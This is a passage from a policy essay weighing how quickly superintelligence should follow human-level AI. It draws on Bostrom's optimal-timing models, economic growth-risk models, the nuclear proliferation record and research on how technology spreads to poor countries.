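| Risk halves every year, death rate doubles | 84% | 84% | 47% |
| Risk falls 5% a year | 80% | 77% | 62% |

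A fifteen-year wait does badly in every row because nearly a third of people would die of ordinary causes before the launch, or more than half if the death rate doubled. The choice between six months and three years depends mainly on how fast safety work reduces the risk, and estimating that requires evidence from real AI systems.

However, an annual death rate of one in forty, or 2.5%, is too high for modelling a short wait. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. His constant rate gives the right average lifespan, but it places many deaths in the next few years that would actually happen much later. With a rate of 0.75%, the best wait in the main example rises from 2.5 years to a little over four. Even if the risk fell by only 5% a year, waiting several years would be worthwhile.

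### Impatience and the value of extra years

Bostrom then allows for people caring less about the distant future. He mostly uses a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes a year of life a decade from now worth about three quarters of a year today. At that rate, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 and the ordinary 40 about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much. This lowers the highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never launching from 97% to about 44%.

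Launching earlier becomes more attractive if life after the launch is twice as good as life now. However, diminishing returns on extra years of life favour waiting. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, which suggests that they value the first extra decades more than later ones.

These are some of the delays he calculates:

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Basic model | With 3% discounting | With discounting, better lives and diminishing returns |
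|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 6.8 months | 7.5 months | 4.4 months |
| 20% | 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29.1 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 12.5 years |

Most of the waits are under ten years. They are longest when safety work moves at a moderate pace, because fast work is soon finished and very slow work achieves too little to justify waiting. When safety work is slow, though, the length of the wait can depend almost entirely on how people value distant years. In the fourth row, it goes from zero to 29 years and back down to about four as that valuation changes.

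Launching at the best time can still be risky. On the assumptions in the last column, if the risk starts at 20% or more and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's decision-maker launches when it is still around 20%. If the risk falls by 50% a year, it is about 4% at launch.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety work has proceeded at a steady pace so far, but Bostrom thinks it would speed up once researchers had the AGI system itself, because they could then study it directly and use it to help. He therefore divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before it is deployed at scale.

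In a typical scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of Phase 2, then 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. If AGI is available now, the best pause is about four months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for a risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for a risk of 80% or more. If AGI is still years away, safety work in Phase 1 will already have removed some of the risk, so the best pause is usually shorter.

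Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1. Suppose AGI would normally take five years and the starting risk is 20%. The best plan would be to get AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning reach AGI quickly, then take care over deploying it.

In terms of the wider debate, this means an early arrival followed by a short interval, though not the shortest possible. The match is imperfect because he declines to define AGI and superintelligence precisely, and his pause is a delay in deployment. Still, 1.3 years falls between the six-month and three-year intervals.

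That number deserves little weight. Many of the best pauses are exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, the points where Bostrom assumed safety work would slow down. A starting risk of 20% falls to about 14% after 0.3 years and 10.5% after 1.3 years, but another five years only bring it down to 8%. If the first burst of progress lasted three years instead of a few months, the best pause would probably be longer. The general point that time is worth most while safety work is going fastest doesn't depend on his dates.

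In another version, the decision-maker does not know the risk but learns about it from tests. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so the tests can identify a very risky system but can hardly distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%. The best policy is to launch sooner after passes and later after failures. If AGI is available now, the average wait ranges from 1.4 years for a system that starts with a 1% risk to 8.9 years for one that starts with a 99% risk. Bostrom stresses that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

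### War and medicine during the wait

This model represents war mainly through the death rate. Bostrom thinks systems close to AGI could make the world more dangerous, for instance by enabling more people to make biological weapons or by raising the stakes of great-power rivalry enough to cause a war. If AGI is available now and the starting risk is 20%, doubling the death rate during Phase 2 shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

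Doubling his death rate, however, would mean about 200 million extra deaths a year, more than any war in history has caused. A 10% yearly chance of a war that killed a quarter of humanity would have the same average effect. With the illustrative 2% yearly risk of war used earlier and the same share of people killed, the best wait in the simplified model falls only from 2.5 years to 2.3. So for people who think like Bostrom's decision-maker, an ordinary fear of war is a weak reason to hurry.

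The fear of defeat could be a much stronger reason to hurry. If a government thinks losing to a rival would be as bad for its people as death, it would add the yearly chance of defeat to m. In the main example, if that chance is above about 15%, the government should launch immediately and accept the full 20% risk of catastrophe, even though safety work would halve the risk within a year.

Much like premise F6, the model also assumes that approaching the launch faster does not make each year more dangerous. Bargaining theory gives reason to doubt this.

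Better medicine would have the opposite effect to war, because people who expected to live much longer without superintelligence would lose less by waiting. Bostrom considers an extreme case in which the death rate falls to one in 1,400 as soon as AGI is available but before its launch. With a discount rate of 1.5% and a starting risk of 50%, the best pause is then 14.9 years. He doubts that such a fall would happen quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach people.

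Some readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Nick Bostrom never estimated how likely ageing research was to succeed without superintelligence. He replied in the paper's discussion thread that this research had been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took this as another reason to have any pause as late as possible. A long wait between human-level AI and superintelligence could also be easier to justify if human-level AI turned out to be good at medicine.

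### Who should want to hurry

The best launch date depends on the person. Bostrom argues that old and sick people should generally prefer an earlier launch because they may not live to see a later, safer one. Poor and miserable people should generally prefer it too, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, should therefore want to launch sooner than the earlier figures suggest.

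Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less time to wait because, on average, they have fewer years left to live than people in rich countries. Poor countries' younger populations narrow this gap but do not close it, because people in rich countries live so much longer.

He also considers the view that seventy years make a full life and that later years add little. That view would favour the young, who have more to lose from an early launch, and so justify a longer wait. He rejects it, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

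This assumes that poor people would receive the treatments, and it seems to support the poverty argument for a short interval only if they would. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and says that who gains, as opposed to when, is outside his paper's scope. One reader asked what would happen if only billionaires lived to 1,400. There are about 3,000 of them, so the average life expectancy of everyone alive would rise by about four hours.

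Poor people might accept a large risk even if their chance of receiving the treatments were small. The simple model allows a risk of up to about 25% for somebody with 40 years left and a 1% chance of getting 1,400, but no risk is worth taking for somebody with no chance at all. Premise F4 therefore matters as much to Bostrom's distributional claim as to the poverty argument, and the history of earlier technologies is a better guide to F4 than any timing model.

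The link post *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* points out that Western politicians tend to be old, which gives them a personal reason to rush. They are also far more likely than a farmer in Chad to be among the first to get treatment.

### Future generations and consent

The most common objection to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it leaves out future people. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, argued in the discussion of the paper that this choice settles the answer in advance. He thought that if earlier generations had reasoned the same way, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

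Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought it was worth working out because it might be part of a better view. He added that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Habryka accepted that, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

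In the simplified model, somebody who cares only about humanity's survival should set m to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, not the death rate. If that is 0.1%, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and halves every year, the best wait is about seven years. If the AI risk falls by only 5% a year, the best wait is 46 years, whereas counting only the survival of people alive today gave a reason to launch immediately. Of the three intervals, fifteen years now gives humanity the best chance of survival in both cases.

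Even a small concern for future people makes the wait much longer. One reader rebuilt Bostrom's basic model and asked how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years. People alive today would expect to live about 1,008 more years, down from 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

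In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree, which would amount to a ban, is too much to ask, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that most people would accept anything like the risks in Bostrom's tables in return for a thousand years of life, though it would take surveys to find out what people say they want.

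The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A patient normally decides whether to have an operation, whereas a launch would put everybody at risk, including people who had refused. When Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar complaint in the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom answered that one can study the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it. He also expected the actual decision to come from processes that were neither ideal nor fully legitimate. That is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but a lack of consent could lead to conflict as well as being an ethical problem, because a government that had not agreed to a one-in-five risk of extinction might try to prevent the launch by force.

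### When nobody controls the date

Bostrom models the launch as a single event with one decision-maker. He acknowledges that deployment would probably come gradually, through many separate advances, but expects the same trade-offs to apply. They would apply less well if some early deployments were harmless and informative, because society could then learn from using weak systems before taking a large risk, and would not have to choose between waiting and launching.

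He also acknowledges that nobody fully controls the date, and that an attempt to delay the launch could make matters worse. His list of possible failures is long. Several of them could lead to conflict:

- Calls for a pause could draw attention to AI's strategic importance and make countries compete harder.
- Countries could agree to pause and then cheat, or accuse each other of cheating.
- Development could continue in secret or move to less cooperative countries.
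- An exemption for national security could shift work to the armed forces.
- The economy could go into recession, leaving people to fight over a fixed amount of wealth.
- Enforcement could require a control system that grows into totalitarian government.

Other failures concern safety and politics. A pause might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would do more good. Badly designed rules might produce paperwork instead of safety. If people ignored warnings and no disaster followed, they might stop listening to those who gave them. Campaigners could turn violent, and AI companies could unite against safety researchers. During the pause, the world would remain exposed to dangers that better AI might have reduced. Computing hardware and algorithms might also keep improving, making progress explosive once the pause ended. The pause might never end if the people in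 charge always preferred to wait a little longer.

A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that many of these describe failed pauses rather than drawbacks of successful ones, and that controls on nuclear material had not made the world totalitarian. That is fair, but a government deciding whether to attempt a pause has to consider the chance of failure.

Bostrom sees the fewest dangers in a pause by a developer that is already ahead, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the current lead is only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses in his tables. He thinks that if the United States and China were equally advanced, they might manage to suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centres were idle.

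### Danger per year and danger per step

Bostrom puts the AI risk into a single moment, whereas in Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) the risk lasts as long as people use the technology. Jones's planner weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction, deciding how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same extinction risk every year.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. In the simplest version of the model, the planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the planner stops after 40 years, when consumption has risen about 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. If each doubling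 adds only half as much as the one before, the planner stops after 4.5 years, with a total risk of about 4%.

People who are already comfortable have little reason to risk their lives for more money. But Bostrom notes, in summarizing earlier work, that Jones's planner tolerates much more risk if AI also reduces deaths from other causes. This is why Bostrom's decision-maker, who stands to gain mostly extra years of life, is so willing to gamble.

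Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. He later found a coding error, and the corrected program showed that pausing was best in some cases where this did not appear in his original results.

A long interval between human-level and superhuman AI adds to the risk if human-level AI is dangerous every year that people use it. But if most of the danger lies in the step to superhuman AI, a long interval gives people time to make that step safer.

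In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give two reasons why faster technological progress in general could reduce the total risk of catastrophe. It shortens the time a society spends at each dangerous level of technology, and it makes people richer sooner, which makes them willing to sacrifice more for safety. The risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, as pollution is supposed to do when countries develop, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. The abstract of a later version, reprinted on Marginal Revolution (2025), concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may well be high.

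They also describe when faster growth becomes more dangerous. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, they distinguish the risk of staying in a dangerous state from the risk of moving to a new one. Doing the same risky experiments sooner does not change their total risk. But if doing them twice as fast more than doubles the yearly risk, acceleration increases the risk of moving. The safest speed is then finite, though still above zero as long as staying carries any risk.

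The same reasoning applies to the transition interval, as an example with invented numbers shows. The yearly risk of war is still 2%, the step to superhuman AI carries a 6% risk if the interval is three years, and halving the interval doubles the risk of the step. The total risk is then about 37% for six months, 12% for three years and 27% for fifteen years. Most of the risk comes from the step at six months and from war at fifteen years. The safest interval in this example is about three years, or a little over six if the step were four times as dangerous.

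The argument about wealth is harder to apply. Carl Shulman, an AI researcher, objected to Aschenbrenner's original version in a comment quoted under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He argued that it treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world about how much consumption to trade for safety. Competing governments may not behave like that, however rich they become. The philosopher David Thorstad also found the Kuznets-curve argument unconvincing as a reason to expect the danger to pass, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*. Even if the argument is right in general, a six-month interval would give people very little time to become richer and spend the money on safety.

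## The nuclear record: how states reacted to sudden and gradual shifts in power

Many times since 1945, governments have seen that a rival would soon have its first atomic bombs, and they have usually not attacked to prevent it. These cases are evidence about whether a rapid shift in power tempts the side losing power to attack, because a country that builds its first bombs soon becomes much harder to coerce or invade.

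### Four years of monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. During those four years it could have attacked the Soviet programme without fear of nuclear retaliation, and several prominent people thought it should.

In 1946, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, said that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy the nuclear capacity of any country it did not fully trust before that country could become a threat (quoted in Malin 2009, *Using Military Force to Prevent Proliferation*). *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon, names the mathematician John von Neumann, General Curtis LeMay and Winston Churchill, then out of office, as other supporters of preventive action. The philosopher Bertrand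 Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, also publicly backed a form of preventive war, as Perkins shows in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* maintains that the American government never seriously considered preventive war. Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000) gives reason to doubt that. In December 1947 a board evaluating the atomic tests at Bikini reported that the United States must be ready to strike before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this and bracketed the relevant paragraphs before sending the report to the White House. Harry Truman never adopted the policy, and he wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." In 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, the Air Force removed General Orvil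 Anderson as head of its Air War College for publicly advocating preventive war.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* gives most weight to a moral explanation: Americans did not think of themselves as people who start wars. *NSC 68*, a secret U.S. policy paper from April 1950, also called a surprise attack morally corrosive. It added the military objection that atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia.

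The bombs were also scarce. According to the Department of Energy, the United States had two in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Gentile describes a 1949 military study that estimated an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry and might make the population more determined to fight. In 1947 the United States had enough bombs for less than a fifth of those cities.

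American officials also thought they had more time. *CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* describes a CIA report of 24 August 1949 that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, attributes the error partly to tight Soviet security and partly to analysts who treated the nuclear question as a side issue. In the bargaining model, the CIA's estimate would have given the United States a reason to wait, because its monopoly did not seem likely to end in the coming year.

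Truman's decision not to attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly is therefore only weak evidence against premise G3, that a rapid shift in power makes preventive attack more tempting. He might have decided differently if he had had a thousand bombs and an accurate forecast of when the Soviets would build their own.

*NSC 68* predicted that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise attack by 1954. It recommended rearming quickly, an option that the simple bargaining model leaves out. The American stockpile grew from 299 weapons in 1950 to 841 in 1952. Rearming avoided an immediate war but committed both countries to an arms race.

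### The crises up to 1962

In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba to the deep uncertainty between the superpowers from 1945 to 1962. This supports her case for moving quickly through the uncertain years before AGI, but some of these crises fit her argument better than others.

Korea fits best. In January 1950 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, described a line that the United States would defend in Asia, and South Korea was outside it. North Korea invaded in June, and the United States went to war after all. Berlin is more doubtful. When the Soviet Union blockaded the western half of the city in 1948, both sides knew that only the United States had the bomb. Neither knew how far the other would go, but their interests also conflicted over who would control Germany.

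The Cuban missile crisis had more to do with capability. In the late 1950s Americans had feared that the Soviet Union would soon have many more long-range missiles than they did. *Historical Trends on Preemption* points out that this "missile gap" was illusory and that the United States was ahead. It suggests that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, might have sent medium-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 either to protect the island from invasion or to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. If the second reason is right, better information would not have prevented the crisis, because the Soviet Union really was weaker and wanted to catch up. Secrecy made matters worse, since Soviet officials had denied any plan to put missiles there.

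After the United States blockaded Cuba, the crisis ended in a bargain. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, and President John F. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct communications line and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. The seventeen years up to 1962 give some support to premise F5, that danger builds while rivals fear each other. But relations became more predictable afterwards, which suggests the yearly risk can also fall.

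### Programmes that states attacked or spared

Kennedy also considered attacking China's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the options included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants. American officials decided against it, partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe, and China tested a bomb in 1964. During a border crisis in 1969, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear sites, even though China by then had a small arsenal, but it did not attack. This crisis is probably the closest parallel to a modern contest over AI between the United States and China, because both sides already had nuclear weapons.

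Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The Iraqi reactor, Osirak, was a French-supplied research reactor under international inspection, and the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The Syrian reactor, built with North Korean help, was not yet running. The Israeli prime minister had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the bombing would be easy but expected "severe blowback" from attacking a country without warning. Each programme depended on one main facility, and neither country was close to having a bomb.

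Attacks like these have delayed nuclear programmes, but not by much. Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays, and wartime attacks did less because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The most successful attacks came long before the target was close to a bomb, when an attack is also hardest to justify under international law. An attack can also strengthen the target's resolve. Malin quotes Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, as saying that "Until Israel's attack, we were only dabbling", and that Iraq then poured resources into the programme for ten years.

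Iran was a much harder target, with several important sites. Kreps and Fuhrmann warned in 2011 that Iran lacked many of the conditions behind earlier successes. Israel and the United States nevertheless bombed Iran for 12 days in June 2025. According to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all its uranium-enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which inspectors have never visited. The two countries struck nuclear sites again in 2026. In October the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, said there was no evidence that Iran had repaired the damage, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026).

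Iran has not let inspectors back into the sites bombed in June 2025. Before the attacks, it had built up about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, most of the way to weapons grade. In June 2026 the IAEA had no information on the stockpile, according to Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). At the end of November Iran was still refusing inspections and wanted the agency to condemn the attacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026). The attacks delayed Iran's nuclear program for an unknown length of time, but outsiders now know less about what remains of it.

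The speed of a nuclear programme does not predict whether other states attacked it. The Soviet programme produced a bomb within six years, and nobody attacked it. Iran had been enriching uranium for nearly two decades when the bombing of its nuclear sites began. The slow pace allowed time for diplomacy, including a 2015 agreement that limited enrichment. But the United States left that agreement in 2018, and the extra years gave Iran's enemies more opportunities to attack. On this evidence, a slow AI transition is safer only if governments use the time to reach agreements that last.

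### What makes an attack more likely

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009; journal version 2010) was the first large statistical study of attacks on nuclear programs. Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a country struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They then used these cases to test hypotheses from four explanations.

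Perceived threat mattered most, as states were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive once it had them. The results did not support the common view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation holds attackers back. In his own survey, Fuhrmann identifies a history of violent conflict between the two countries and a highly authoritarian government in the country building the bomb as the two main influences on perceived threat. Every strike he found on a country without nuclear weapons was against a non-democracy, although several democracies had considered building a bomb or had built one.

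Fox and colleagues (2020) reran the analysis in Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) with the original data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. An estimate nearly three times its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance if the statistical model is right. The rerun confirms the calculation, but it cannot show that the data set is complete or that past conflict causes the attacks.

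The data set includes plans as well as strikes, and a threat that makes leaders consider an attack may not be enough to make them carry it out. Fear of the consequences may matter more when they decide whether to go ahead. According to Fuhrmann, this fear helped keep the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and India from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s.

The balance of power before the shift may matter as well. *Unfair Fights*, which extends the bargaining model, finds that preventive conflict over a new nuclear capability is more likely when the rising state starts out much weaker. By this account, two countries approaching equality are not especially dangerous. The finding fits Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria, and American restraint towards the Soviet Union.

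These findings give mixed evidence on whether the United States might attack a Chinese AI programme. The two countries fought each other in Korea, and China is authoritarian, so both of Fuhrmann's main factors suggest some danger of such an attack. Their rough equality and their nuclear weapons suggest the opposite. A weaker country that tried to build frontier AI against a superpower's wishes might be in more danger than either.

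### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority control the nuclear industry everywhere and that the United States then destroy its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first and set up international control afterwards, and it would not give up its veto over punishment for violations.

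*Historical Trends on Preemption* suggests that Stalin feared the political effect of foreign managers working inside the Soviet Union, and that he was determined to have his own bomb anyway. The plan would also have left the United States with a hidden advantage. If the agreement had collapsed, every country would have raced to build bombs, and the United States would probably have won because it had built them before. This is a commitment problem, because the United States could not give up its scientists' knowledge of how to build bombs, even if it destroyed its weapons.

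By 1950 American officials had a similar worry about the Soviet Union. *NSC 68* warned that a deal covering only atomic weapons would disarm the United States more than the Soviets, who had larger armies and might use them once the bombs were gone.

A longer monopoly might not have saved the plan, because more time would not have changed each side's belief that the other's preferred order of steps would leave it exposed. The plan's failure is a reason not to assume that leading states can trust or check one another well enough to go slowly together (premise G5). An agreement to delete an advanced AI system would face the same difficulty, since the system's developers would still know how to train another.

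### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, had a more modest aim. It accepted the five countries that already had nuclear weapons and tried to stop the weapons from spreading further. The other signatories promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their civilian facilities. In return, they would get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five would negotiate towards disarmament.

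Most members had other reasons to join besides those rewards. *Historical Trends on Preemption* traces the idea to Irish proposals at the United Nations in 1959 and 1960 and argues that many countries felt safer without nuclear weapons as long as their neighbours had none either. The superpowers also pressured their allies and could withhold technical assistance from countries that refused to sign. Critics in India and Italy objected that the inspections intruded on their countries' domestic affairs.

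Countries without nuclear weapons have mostly kept their promise not to acquire them. Only four more states have nuclear weapons today than in 1968: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which joined but later left. But compliance depends partly on what others do. Kaplow analysed nuclear weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010 and found that members were more likely to pursue the bomb when others had recently committed more violations.

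The Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of access to civilian nuclear technology has had mixed results. Supplier countries have sold reactors to many members, but they are reluctant to share enrichment technology, which can also produce material for bombs. Some countries have gained access without being members. Africa's only working nuclear power station, in South Africa, opened seven years before the country joined the treaty. In 2008 the main suppliers agreed to sell civilian nuclear technology to India, which had tested bombs and never joined. Membership also did not guarantee a reactor's safety. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 even though it was under international inspection.

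According to the NNSA, the agency responsible for American warheads, the United States had 3,748 in September 2023, 88% fewer than at the peak of 31,255 in 1967. About two thirds of that reduction came after the Berlin Wall fell, which suggests that the end of the Cold War contributed more to it than the promise to poorer countries to disarm. None of the five states that made that promise has disarmed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Planning for the Unthinkable* (2025) describes a decade of larger and better arsenals, particularly in China.

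For most poor countries, joining the treaty meant forgoing nuclear weapons, which they had little prospect of building and many did not want. Restraint in AI would be a bigger sacrifice if it meant giving up a technology their people needed to earn a living. The treaty's disarmament promise also had no deadline, so poor countries could do little when the nuclear powers failed to fulfil it.

### From reactors to data centres

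Nuclear weapons are easier to count than AI systems, but nuclear programmes have not always been visible. The CIA misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by almost four years. American aircraft did not bomb some Iraqi nuclear facilities in 1991 because the United States did not know about them. In November 2026 the IAEA did not know exactly where Iran's underground enrichment plant at Isfahan was, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). A large data centre may be easier to find than an underground enrichment plant, though harder to assess from outside.

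A more important difference is how quickly AI can be copied. The United States took four years to go from two atomic bombs to 170, while a company that had just trained a superhuman AI could run many copies almost immediately on the computers it used for training. The United States held back in the 1940s partly because it had too few bombs to win a war, and that reason might not apply to AI.

Copying could also end a monopoly sooner. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project passed on designs that engineers then took years to turn into a weapon, whereas a thief who copied an AI model would have the finished system and need only the computers to run it. In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage wrote in 2025 that the leading AI companies were far from ready to stop skilled state hackers. The ease of copying would also make bombing less useful. Israel could stop work at Osirak by destroying one reactor,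 but an attack on a data centre might leave copies of its models elsewhere.

Governments built the first atomic bombs, while private companies develop most frontier AI. Kreps points out that these companies' timetables and incentives can differ from their governments', so a company's decision could start a crisis that no government intended. Truman could refuse to use his bombs, but a president who wanted to reassure China today might first have to persuade several competing companies to slow down.

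There are also very few cases. Only one country has ever had a nuclear monopoly, and many of the attacks on nuclear facilities were against just two countries, Iraq and Iran. The cases most like a superpower contest over AI are the American decisions about the Soviet Union in the 1940s and China in the 1960s, and the Soviet decision about China in 1969. None led to an attack. But even if the chance of an attack had been 63% each time, all three would have passed without one about one time in twenty.

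## How quickly new technology reaches poor countries

Premise F4 of the poverty argument is that superhuman AI ends the shortage and that its benefits reach poor countries soon after it arrives. If that is true, each year cut from the interval means one less year of hardship. But a technology can reach a country without helping most of its people much, as when a capital has electric light for decades while the villages around it have none. Economists therefore measure the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its first real use in a country, separately from the intensity of use, which is how much the country uses it from then on.

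### Earlier arrival, unequal use

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over the last two centuries. The average lag was 45 years, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

To measure intensity as well, Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, relied on a pattern in how technologies spread. Suppose you plot the number of telephone lines in a country, relative to the size of its economy, on a logarithmic scale over time. The curve climbs steeply at first and then bends towards a steadier rise. Other countries' curves have nearly the same shape, but they sit further to the right if the telephone arrived later, which gives the adoption lag, and lower down if people ended up using it less, which gives the intensity. Because a curve bends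 most in its early years, its shape shows roughly when the technology arrived even if the records start later.

Comin and Mestieri estimated the shape of each technology's adoption curve mainly from data for the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest records. They then fitted the curves to data on 25 technologies in 139 countries and discarded about a third of the estimates as implausible or imprecise. In the rest, the average adoption lag was 42 years. It was 130 years for spinning spindles, 47 for electricity, 14 for mobile phones and 6 for the internet. These lags start at invention, so they include years when rich countries had not yet adopted the technology either.

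Adoption lags have shortened faster in poor countries than in rich ones, but the gap in how intensively they use a technology is wider for recent technologies than for those invented 200 years ago. Comin and Mestieri found that non-Western countries used a technology at 47% of the Western intensity on average, even after allowing for the effect of lower incomes on demand.

Differences in when countries adopt technology and how intensively they use it have a large effect on incomes. Average income in Western countries (here including Japan) was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a growth model, the income gap grew 2.9-fold, compared with 3.9-fold in reality. Late arrival accounted for much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use for the divergence in the twentieth. They did not try to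 explain why intensity diverged, but they mention possible causes such as missing roads, scarce credit and interest groups that use politics to limit a technology.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' use of a typical technology converges by about 4% a year, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. This and the finding above can both be true, because each new technology opens a new gap before the old ones have closed.

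Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies for the World Intellectual Property Organization, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. The averages hardly changed, with a lag of 41 years and an intensity of 53% in developing countries. These are some of their estimates:

| Technology | Invented | Average lag | Intensity relative to advanced economies |
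|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 43% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

Fink and colleagues think the figures for mobile networks suggest that digital technology may narrow the old gap. But they measured 4G coverage by the number of people within range of a signal, so a village near a mast counts even if nobody there can afford a phone. The intensity for mobile phones and the internet is still under half.

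Extending their trend for developing countries to a technology invented in 2029 gives a lag of about seven years. Using only the trend since 1990 gives little more than one year, but that trend is based on just the three mobile networks. The ten years assumed earlier for the benefits of superhuman AI to reach a poor country may therefore be too long an estimate of the time until somebody there first uses them, but it could be far too short an estimate of the time until most people benefit.

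### Covid-19 vaccines

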